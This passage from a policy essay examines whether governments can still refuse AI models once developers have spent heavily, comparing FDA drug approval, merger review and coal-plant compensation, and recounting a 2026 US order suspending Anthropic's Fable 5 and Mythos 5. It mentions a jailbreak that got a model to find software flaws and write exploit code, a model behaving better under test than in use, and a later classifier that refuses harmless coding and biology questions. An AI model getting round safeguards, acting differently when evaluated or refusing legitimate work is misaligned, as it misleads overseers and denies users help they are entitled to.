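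A tariff like this removes some of the developer's allies, because households no longer lose if a site closes. The developer has more to lose, so it will fight a threshold rule harder but will also accept more expensive conditions to avoid one. The tariff doesn't reduce the total loss, since the power lines cost the same whoever pays for them, so a regulator who counts everyone's dollars equally would be no more willing to refuse than before.

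### Does anger at buildings become support for refusing models?

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026. It found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78% thought the same about data centers. Majorities in both parties agreed, including 68% of Republicans on AI, as did 73% of people who use AI every day. Using AI does not seem to turn many people against regulation in general, though they might react differently if the government took away a tool they relied on.

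People can want more regulation without wanting the government to keep a particular model off the market. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, finds that Americans have mixed views of AI but overwhelmingly dislike data centers, and that only 16% name AI as a policy priority. Companies can also address the objections to data centers without changing their models. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports polling in which support for statewide moratoria weakens if companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and limit local environmental damage.

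A neighbor who dislikes a data center's noise has a reason to oppose the building but no local reason to care which models are trained there. If a government refuses one model, the same building will run another. The election results fit this distinction, since candidates who campaigned against data centers won statewide races, while Bores, who was known for regulating the models, lost his primary. One primary with heavy spending on both sides can't settle the matter.

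Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new data centers that would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The moratorium would use the industry's need for more data centers as leverage to win rules about models, so it would work only while companies still wanted to build. In April, the NYU Stern center thought such a bill was unlikely to pass. Even if the new Congress passed one, President Trump could veto it.

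### Paying for a refusal

Compensation could make refusing a model easier. In the one-gigawatt example, refusing a single model cost the developer at most $5.7 billion, roughly what Germany promised its lignite companies. A government could afford that occasionally. Compensation for a threshold rule would cost much more, because every frontier developer and many of their landlords would have claims.

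As the bargaining example showed, a developer sure of full repayment after a refusal will build however dangerous its project is. Partial repayment has a weaker effect. In that example, the developer gains $2 billion if the government approves its finished project and loses $2 billion if the government refuses. Without compensation, building is profitable on average only if the chance of refusal is below 50%. A promise to repay half of the loss raises that limit to 67%.

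Sen and von Schickfus (2020), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, studied the share prices of German utilities as the government developed a proposal to cut coal power. They found that investors took the risk of closures into account but also expected the government to compensate the owners.

A government may also hesitate to refuse if it would have to pay compensation. Germany's new Datteln 4 coal plant began operating in May 2020, while the country was preparing its coal law, although an expert commission had advised against starting new plants. The government had worried about what it would owe the owner.

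Governments can limit the incentive to overbuild by paying only for assets that existed before they announced the rule. Germany's hard-coal auctions instead lowered the maximum payment over successive rounds, so owners lost money by holding out. A government could also pay the people who did not choose to build the asset, such as a utility's other customers or a town that loses tax revenue. That would leave the developer with fewer allies without reimbursing it for a model it should not have trained. But towns that expected such payments might become more willing to host the next data center.

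## How do drug and merger regulators keep the power to say no?

A drug company gets no compensation when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses its product, although it has usually spent a great deal by then. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median development cost was $708 million, and the mean was $1.31 billion because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Both figures include the cost of capital and an allowance for drugs that failed. Median direct spending was $150 million.

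If the FDA refuses a drug, the company recovers little of what it spent on development, because most of that money paid for trials of one molecule. The FDA still refuses drugs often enough to show that sunk cost alone does not decide these cases.

### Where drugs fail

In the ten years to 2023, about nine in ten of the drugs that failed after entering Phase III, the last and most expensive stage of trials, failed before the company applied for FDA approval. Over that period, 55.0% of drugs that entered Phase III got through it, and the FDA approved 91.8% of applications, according to *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024). A drug starting Phase III therefore had about an even chance of reaching the market. Some companies stopped for commercial reasons, but many stopped because they could see that the results would not satisfy the FDA.

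Chancellor counts each use of a drug separately, which probably raises the approval rate. A 2014 study by Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA looked at 302 applications, all for entirely new drugs, filed between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half at the first attempt and 73.5% in the end, turning away about a quarter. About another quarter were approved on a later attempt, after a median delay of 435 days.

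Some of these refusals are compatible with the lock-in claim. Even a regulator who adds up everyone's gains and losses will refuse a finished drug that does more harm than good. But the FDA also refuses drugs whose benefits are unproven, some of which probably work. A regulator who looked only at the expected outcome would approve some of those.

### The default and the burden of proof

The federal drug statute (govinfo, *Title 21—Food and Drugs*) prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but if it misses the deadline, the drug is still illegal to sell.

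The 1906 US drug law let officials act only after a product was on sale. A 1938 law required companies to apply first, but a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak. Merrell pressed her to approve the drug, but she repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By late 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required drugs to have FDA approval before they could be sold, and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

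A drug company has to supply the evidence for its product. The FDA must refuse a drug if there is too little information to judge its safety, or if well-controlled studies do not provide "substantial evidence" that it is effective. None of the grounds for refusal in the section of the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile concerns how much the applicant has spent. The Atomic Energy Act also kept investment out of the decision, but drug reviewers have a further advantage because doubt counts against the applicant.

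The earlier example of uncertain tests shows how the burden of proof affects whether a developer wants reliable ones. When tests couldn't tell a mild danger from a grave one, the regulator approved the finished model and the developer earned 6. A reliable test would have led to refusal one time in three and cut the developer's average return to about 4.7, so the developer was better off without it. If the developer instead has to prove that the harm is low, ambiguous tests lead to refusal and leave it with a salvage value of 2, so it would pay up to 2.7 for a reliable test.

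Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term approval regulation for a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that combining the test requirement with the power to refuse makes firms test more than they otherwise would. It also gives a drug company a reason to deal honestly with officials, because most of its profit comes from new drugs that it will have to bring to the same agency later.

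Fines create a weaker incentive. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes regulatory fines in the technology industry as an expense that rich companies budget for. The case of xAI's turbines in Mississippi fits that description, since the largest plausible fine was far below the cost of leaving the data center idle.

The FDA can also remove drugs that people already take. The 1962 law applied to drugs approved since 1938, and the agency's review of some 3,400 products found about 1,050 ineffective. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court considered one of these withdrawals, involving pills that contained a citrus extract. The maker had submitted no adequate studies and claimed an exemption for products already on sale, but it lost. The review took more than 20 years, though, and the patients who lost these drugs gave up little.

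In 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it caused cancer in rats. Congress suspended the ban within months and kept renewing the suspension. As with the pipelines already carrying gas, Congress seems to have acted more to protect customers than to protect the manufacturer's investment.

### Vaccines made before anyone knew whether they worked

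In 2020 the US government paid companies to manufacture Covid vaccines during the trials, so that doses would be ready if the FDA authorized them. It awarded $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca and $1.6 billion to Novavax (WGCU, 2021). Pfizer wanted only an assurance that it would have a buyer, not money in advance. The government was both investor and regulator during an emergency, and the president wanted a vaccine before the November election.

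The FDA granted emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of an application, while ordinary drug approvals take months (Fortune, 2021). But in October 2020, despite resistance from the White House, it asked companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, which made authorization before the presidential election practically impossible.

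The United States ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine before there were any results. ContagionLive's *US Has Millions of AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccines Available* (2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 30 million doses were ready and more than 70 countries had authorized the vaccine. AstraZeneca had still not applied to the FDA. Medical Xpress (2021) attributed the agencies' loss of confidence to the company's alleged lack of transparency. In April 2021 the White House said it would give other countries 60 million doses once the FDA had checked their safety (Connecticut Public, 2021). AstraZeneca gave up on US approval in 2022.

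The FDA never had to refuse this vaccine, because the doses could not be used until the company applied for and won authorization. The vaccine was also easy to do without, because Pfizer and Moderna were supplying enough for every American adult, and other countries wanted the spare doses, so the stockpile kept much of its value.

The FDA has rejected finished vaccine doses that Americans might have used. In June 2021 it told Johnson & Johnson to discard about 60 million Covid-19 vaccine doses from a Baltimore factory because of possible contamination.

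### When drug reviewers give way

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has modeled FDA drug approval as a choice about when to stop waiting. Each month of study improves officials' estimate of a drug's danger, and approval is hard to withdraw without embarrassment. Officials approve the drug once they would lose more by delaying than they would gain from further evidence. Patients, doctors and newspapers can increase that loss by complaining. The model leaves out the company's past spending, so a regulator in it can yield to pressure without considering sunk costs.

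In a 2002 study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000, Carpenter found that reviews were shorter for diseases with richer patient organizations and more media coverage. In 2010 he and six colleagues found that the first drugs for a disease also got faster reviews than later ones. Urgent need could explain part of both patterns, since even an official who ignored lobbying would have good reason to hurry when patients had no alternative.

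Evidence about deadlines is more troubling. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a target date with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the first group, but withdrawals are rare and the plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems afterwards.

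Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found a similar pattern without formal deadlines. Drug approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and the drugs approved then had more reports of serious side effects. Harder cases may take longer and so reach the deadline more often, which would explain some of the 2008 and 2012 results but is less convincing as an explanation for a rush before a holiday.

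The FDA's 2016 approval of Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, shows pressure more directly. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, approved the drug over her reviewers' objections. The main trial had 12 patients, and families had campaigned for approval. According to one of the reviewers, she argued that without approval Sarepta would lack the money to keep studying this drug and others like it. Her concern was future research, so the case is closer to a regulator fearing the loss of future data centers than to one reluctant to waste money already spent on existing ones.

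In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, based on its effect on protein deposits in the brain. Biogen had stopped both of its large trials two years earlier because they seemed likely to fail, and none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. The Alzheimer's Association had urged approval. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

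None of these studies compared drugs by how much their makers had spent, so they cannot show whether sunk cost sways reviewers. But they suggest that an agency with strong legal powers can still relax its standard for people who want the product.

Officials also lose leverage once a drug is on sale. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company run further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008, and companies had fulfilled only 26 of them five years later. A company has to finish the studies it needs for approval, but it can delay those it promised to do afterward. An AI developer could probably do the same with safety work it promised to do after release.

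### Mergers: from undoing deals to waiting for permission

Antitrust officials used to lack the advance review that the FDA has. The Clayton Act of 1914 banned mergers that would harm competition, but companies did not have to tell anyone before merging. In the late 1950s El Paso Natural Gas, California's only outside supplier of gas, bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which had been trying to enter the state. The Justice Department sued after the purchase. According to Baer (1996), then head of the competition bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government won in the Supreme Court seven years later. The Court ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay", but the divestiture took ten more years. El Paso made an estimated $10 million for each year it kept the company, or about $170 million in all.

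El Paso was an extreme case of a common problem. Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but asked a court to halt only 50 of them during the lawsuit, often because it learned of the deal too late. It won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly that period, yet the economist Kenneth Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he studied. In three of the four cases where the remedy worked, the government had stopped the merger before it closed.

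Judges were willing to rule against finished mergers, but by the time officials won, the companies had combined their staff, equipment and customers, and there was no separate competitor left to restore. This delay was a bigger weakness than any lack of resolve among officials. Representative Peter Rodino compared undoing such a merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the FTC's history of the law that followed. The agency had tried requiring advance reports in 1969, but it had no power to make companies wait.

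Merger regulators can object before a large deal closes because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the companies to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the waiting period pauses until the companies supply it, so stalling hurts the companies rather than the government. When Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, tried to buy half of a potential rival in 1995, the FTC prepared to sue and the companies dropped the deal within months.

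The law changed only when officials have to prove their case. They still have to persuade a judge, and if they do nothing the merger goes ahead. Companies can still lose a lot when a merger is refused. AT&T owed T-Mobile's parent company cash and radio spectrum worth about $4 billion after it abandoned their merger in 2011.

The best evidence that timing matters comes from small mergers, which are exempt from notice but subject to the same ban. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examines about 4,000 changes of ownership among US kidney dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report about half of them. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer sell clinics in up to 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even when the buyer gained a monopoly. Patients' survival rates fell by two percentage points,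 from 86%, after exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition.

Mergers exempt from advance notice are smaller, so they may differ from other mergers in other ways. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) addresses this by studying a sudden rise in the size threshold for notice. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes these changes to a lack of information, because officials can't block a deal they don't know about. The results strongly support early notice, but they don't measure how much harder a known merger is to block after it closes.

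### Would either system work for frontier models?

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI systems (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Drug regulation and AI regulation have very different starting points.

| | New drugs | Large mergers | Frontier models in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | The company may not sell | The companies may merge after the waiting period | The developer may release |
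| Who has to prove the case | The company | The government, in court | No licensing statute sets a test |
| Main spending before the decision | Trials of one product | Advisers, financing and contracts | Data centers, experiments and training |
| Reversing a yes | Possible but slow | Rarely fully successful | Impossible once the weights are public |

Drug spending also differs from AI spending because it mostly buys the evidence the regulator needs. An AI developer spends the most on computing, and it could spend $44 billion on a site without learning anything about whether its next model is safe.

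Having few frontier developers would help a regulator in some ways. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best with few firms, since officials can watch them more easily, and very large training runs are visible to whoever supplies the computing. But having so few would also make every refusal a major event. Companies launched 53 new drugs in the United States in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), so refusing one is routine. An AI agency might review only a handful of models a year, each from a company that investors and politicians follow closely.

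The speed of AI development could also both strengthen and weaken a regulator. Under a 1984 law, the US Patent and Trademark Office can extend a drug's patent by up to five years to make up for time lost in trials and review, whereas a frontier model may lead its rivals for only a few months. A 180-day review could use up most of that lead, so the threat of delay would be powerful. The public would also lose less from a refusal if a safer successor was due soon. But developers would push for short deadlines, and the drug studies suggest that officials make more mistakes when they hurry to meet a deadline.

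A larger difference between drugs and AI models is that a developer can use a model internally without releasing it. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, and its maker cannot use it to invent the next drug. A developer may already be using an unreleased model for AI research, and thieves might copy its weights. Refusing release would not remove either risk. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), which is wary of new regulation, finds it more practical to require tests before a developer uses a model to build its successor.

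Carpenter and Ezell see the lack of good tests as perhaps the most important obstacle to approving AI the way regulators approve drugs. Drug reviewers know which organs to watch, and they can estimate the risk of liver damage from thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic harm from AI. Testers who probe a model for flaws tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, much as bank stress tests before 2008 left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use. Users can alter a model after approval, so officials would have to decide how much change makes it a new product.

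The burden of proof gives drug regulators much of their power to refuse, but it is weaker without an accepted test that can show a product is safe. If no such test exists for AI models, a strict agency would have to refuse every powerful model, and a lenient one would be relying on judgment, which lobbyists can influence. The Cato Institute (2026) complained in July that nobody knew what would make a model safe enough for the federal officials already reviewing them. *Certified Safe* (2024), which supports approval regulation for frontier AI, therefore lists several steps that governments should take before adopting it.

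Foreign competition would put more pressure on an AI regulator than on the FDA. A country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own patients, but a dangerous model released abroad can reach Americans within hours. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter far more for AI. The history of drugs is mildly encouraging, because European regulators long demanded less evidence than the FDA but moved toward the American standard instead of pulling it down. But a government that believes a model will decide a contest with China may not wait for others to adopt its rules. The nearest precedent for such urgency is the Covid vaccines, for which the FDA kept its evidence requirements. However, the FDA was judging a product that people would refuse to take if they thought it unsafe, and generals and intelligence agencies who wanted a powerful model might be much less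 cautious.

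## What happened when governments acted against finished AI models?

No American agency approves AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two finished models that customers were already using. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after the company tightened one model's safeguards and made promises about future models. Italy had done something similar to ChatGPT three years earlier. These cases are the closest thing to a direct test of whether officials can still act after a developer has paid to build a model.

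### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9 it released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

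Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, with help from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Officials then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

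Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic maintains that officials gave it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

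At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

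The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents, and so included some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night but kept its older models running. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argues that no cloud service could have cut off only the people covered, because users can disguise their location and Americans can pass answers on to foreigners.

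American customers lost access to the models because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. The department had not claimed any power over those customers. A developer that learned to verify nationality could keep serving Americans under an identical order, so the order would cost it much less.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply but called the order a mistake. It said the jailbreak exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on such evidence, and predicted that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process for doing so.

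On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees, but Fable remained unavailable. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Bove puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at more than 100. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day.

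In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick wrote he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them and a share of its computing power for government research.

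Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests and sends them to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that after Fable's return, users complained about restricted coding help and refusals of basic biology questions.

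Adding this safeguard to a finished product took about two weeks. A classifier sits outside the model's weights, so a developer can add one without repeating the training run. In the earlier example of pollution controls, having to change a finished building tripled the cost of a device and could prevent a regulator from requiring it. Officials could not count on such a quick remedy if the danger came from the company's own use of the model, or if thieves had copied the weights.

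### Did the department have the power?

The Commerce Department relied on export control law, under which it can require a license to send sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department inform a single company that it needs a license, when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The department does this with an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

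Mayer Brown considers the application to AI novel in several ways. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country.

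Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the second objection. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology. Someone who sends Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on many such answers, a practice known as distillation. But the rules already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

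The essay also notes an exception for software already in wide circulation, which Anthropic might have invoked. A developer that had published its weights would probably have a stronger claim to it. Publication would therefore protect a model both because no government can retrieve the copies and because this law might not apply to them.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. He found its legal theory plausible, at least for the weights and perhaps for answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon, but thought the facts were unclear. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Five days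 later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after that, leaving the department's authority unsettled.

The license requirement for Anthropic came ten days after the executive order in which the president disclaimed mandatory licensing. The two are easier to reconcile on paper, because the disclaimer covers only "this section", the one on the voluntary framework, and another part of the order leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact. They are harder to reconcile in practice, because Anthropic faced a license requirement under an older law while the new order promised developers none. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the two approaches together will affect companies' compliance.

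### From an order to a request

OpenAI had finished its next model, GPT-5.6, and planned to release it to everyone on June 26, but officials asked it to wait. The company instead launched a limited preview for a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. The request followed concerns at two White House offices, and the administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model. Officials cleared it on July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public could use it two days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

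Nobody had ordered OpenAI to limit the launch, and it had no license to lose. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing fits but doesn't prove this, because OpenAI also had a commercial interest in avoiding a cyberattack that used its new model. Sam Altman's reaction is better evidence. He announced the limited launch as "bad news" and said the process was not optimal, so he probably would not have chosen the delay himself. The delay lasted 13 days and cost OpenAI much less than a refusal would have.

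Officials then finished the framework that was supposed to make such reviews routine. On August 3, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted it published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This secrecy gives the largest companies an advantage over developers who have never read the rules.

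Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the nonprofit's September 1 lawsuit seeking the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies. The parties reached an agreement that month. The administration still declined to produce key documents later, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

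GPT-5.6 is therefore the last release whose path through the government is reasonably clear. Developers have launched newer models since July, but the public cannot tell whether officials examined a model before launch, asked for changes or held it back unless the company discloses it. If no interventions are reported, companies may now be settling problems with officials in private, or officials may rarely ask for anything.

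### Suspensions in other countries

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and in April the authority listed the changes it wanted. ChatGPT returned on April 28 after OpenAI published more about its training data, gave Europeans a form to object to its use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

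Several later suspensions followed the same course, as the table shows.

| Product and country | What officials objected to | Length | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy and age checks | Four weeks | Added notices, an objection form and an age question |
| DeepSeek app, South Korea, 2025 | Privacy | About ten weeks, for new downloads only | Revised its privacy policy |
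| Grok, Malaysia and Indonesia, 2026 | Sexual images of real people | About two and three weeks | Restricted image tools and promised safeguards |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States, 2026 | Cyberattack risk | 18 days | Added a classifier and promised early access |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the two sides did not settle quickly. A suspension seems to end soon when the company offers a fix, but it can last longer when the company disputes the regulator's authority.

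Italy, South Korea, Malaysia and Indonesia had little stake in the investment behind these products. OpenAI did not have an office in the European Union when Italy acted. If past spending made officials give way, these countries should have held out longer than the United States did with Anthropic. Italy and South Korea did, although South Korea did not restrict existing users. Malaysia relented sooner. That record is too mixed to show an effect of spending. Even with little investment to protect, officials lifted their restrictions within weeks, once the companies had made the inexpensive changes they wanted.

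### What kind of power did this show?

The June case is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the lock-in claim. Anthropic had paid for the training run, launched the model and begun selling it, but a cabinet secretary still forced it off the market within hours. The company complied, although it thought the order was unjustified. Officials also obtained commitments covering models Anthropic had not yet built, and a competitor then accepted a delay without being ordered to. This is close to what the hold-up claim predicts for a developer that stands to lose a finished product.

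Fable was in "mass use", but it had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and most could return to the model they had used the week before. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned of interruptions mainly for businesses that had already connected Fable to their systems, including those whose software switches to the newest model automatically. The pipelines that survived the loss of their permits had been carrying oil or gas for much longer. Withdrawing a model after a year of use, with no good substitute, would be a much harder test.

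A suspension also costs a developer far less than a refusal. If a model stays competitive for six months, an 18-day suspension uses up about a tenth of that time, while a permanent refusal takes all of it. Even if a whole one-gigawatt site had stood idle throughout the suspension, the cost would have been about $0.4 billion on Epoch AI's figures. A regulator who would never refuse a model might therefore still suspend it, so the episode is weak evidence of whether officials would have kept Fable off the market permanently if no classifier had solved the problem.

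Politics also complicates the case. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Anthropic found in its own tests that several could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had done. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable alone removed little danger, and the government may have been more willing to act against Anthropic than against a developer with friends in the administration. OpenAI's delay suggests that Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, though the pressure on OpenAI was milder.

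### Did the money influence the reversal?

Lutnick said the government lifted the order because of a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's past spending, its customers' losses or the markets led to the decision. Anthropic publicly objected to the order over the evidence, the number of users and the effect on future releases, but did not mention what the models had cost.

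Some outsiders inferred economic motives. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That guess is plausible, but it dates from June 15, before the negotiations had produced anything, and it concerns future business more than money already spent. The House members mentioned investors among those the precedent might affect, but asked only about law and evidence.

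The order in which officials restored access to Mythos is a little more suggestive. Organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure got it back first, and they probably had the most to lose without it. But they were also the easiest users to vet, and a government worried about foreign spies would have started with them anyway.

The evidence about the company's motives is somewhat better. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale weeks earlier, after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Bove argues that open hostility with the administration, and the risk that officials could switch the models off again, could have hindered the sale. If so, the company's need for new money made it more willing to accept conditions. This is Bove's interpretation, not something Anthropic's managers told him.

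Anthropic's investors did not all support it either, since the report that prompted the order came from Amazon, one of the largest. And because Anthropic was still private in June, officials faced no pressure from a falling share price while the models were off.

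## What rules would keep a refusal possible?

The June order took two finished models off the market within hours, but it relied on an export control statute. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that officials are using legally doubtful powers, never designed for frontier AI, without giving the company due process. It calls on Congress to replace those powers as soon as possible.

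A new law could protect refusal by moving the decision to a point where saying no destroys little value, or by making officials willing to say no later. The project in the bargaining example costs $4 billion, brings $10 billion in benefits and recovers half its cost if a regulator refuses it. Before construction, the regulator would refuse it if the harm exceeded $6 billion. After construction, she would refuse it only if the harm exceeded $8 billion.

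### Deciding before the training run

The lightest rule makes a developer tell the government about a large training run before it starts. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI included such a rule for training that used more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Notice requires some paperwork from the company and doesn't let officials stop the run, but it gives them time to prepare tests and to warn the developer that they may refuse the resulting model.

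If the developer instead needs approval before training, officials can refuse a model that does not yet exist, so nobody can steal it or use it inside the company. If the harm were $7 billion, the regulator in the example would refuse before training but approve afterward.

Even this decision comes after a great deal of spending. In the one-gigawatt example, $4 billion of the model's $5 billion cost went on experiments before the final run, and a developer may also have built its data center by then. Requiring approval at this point still works because a refusal would waste little of that money. The rule fails if a developer hides a run or reaches the same ability with less computing than the law's threshold.

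### Approving in stages

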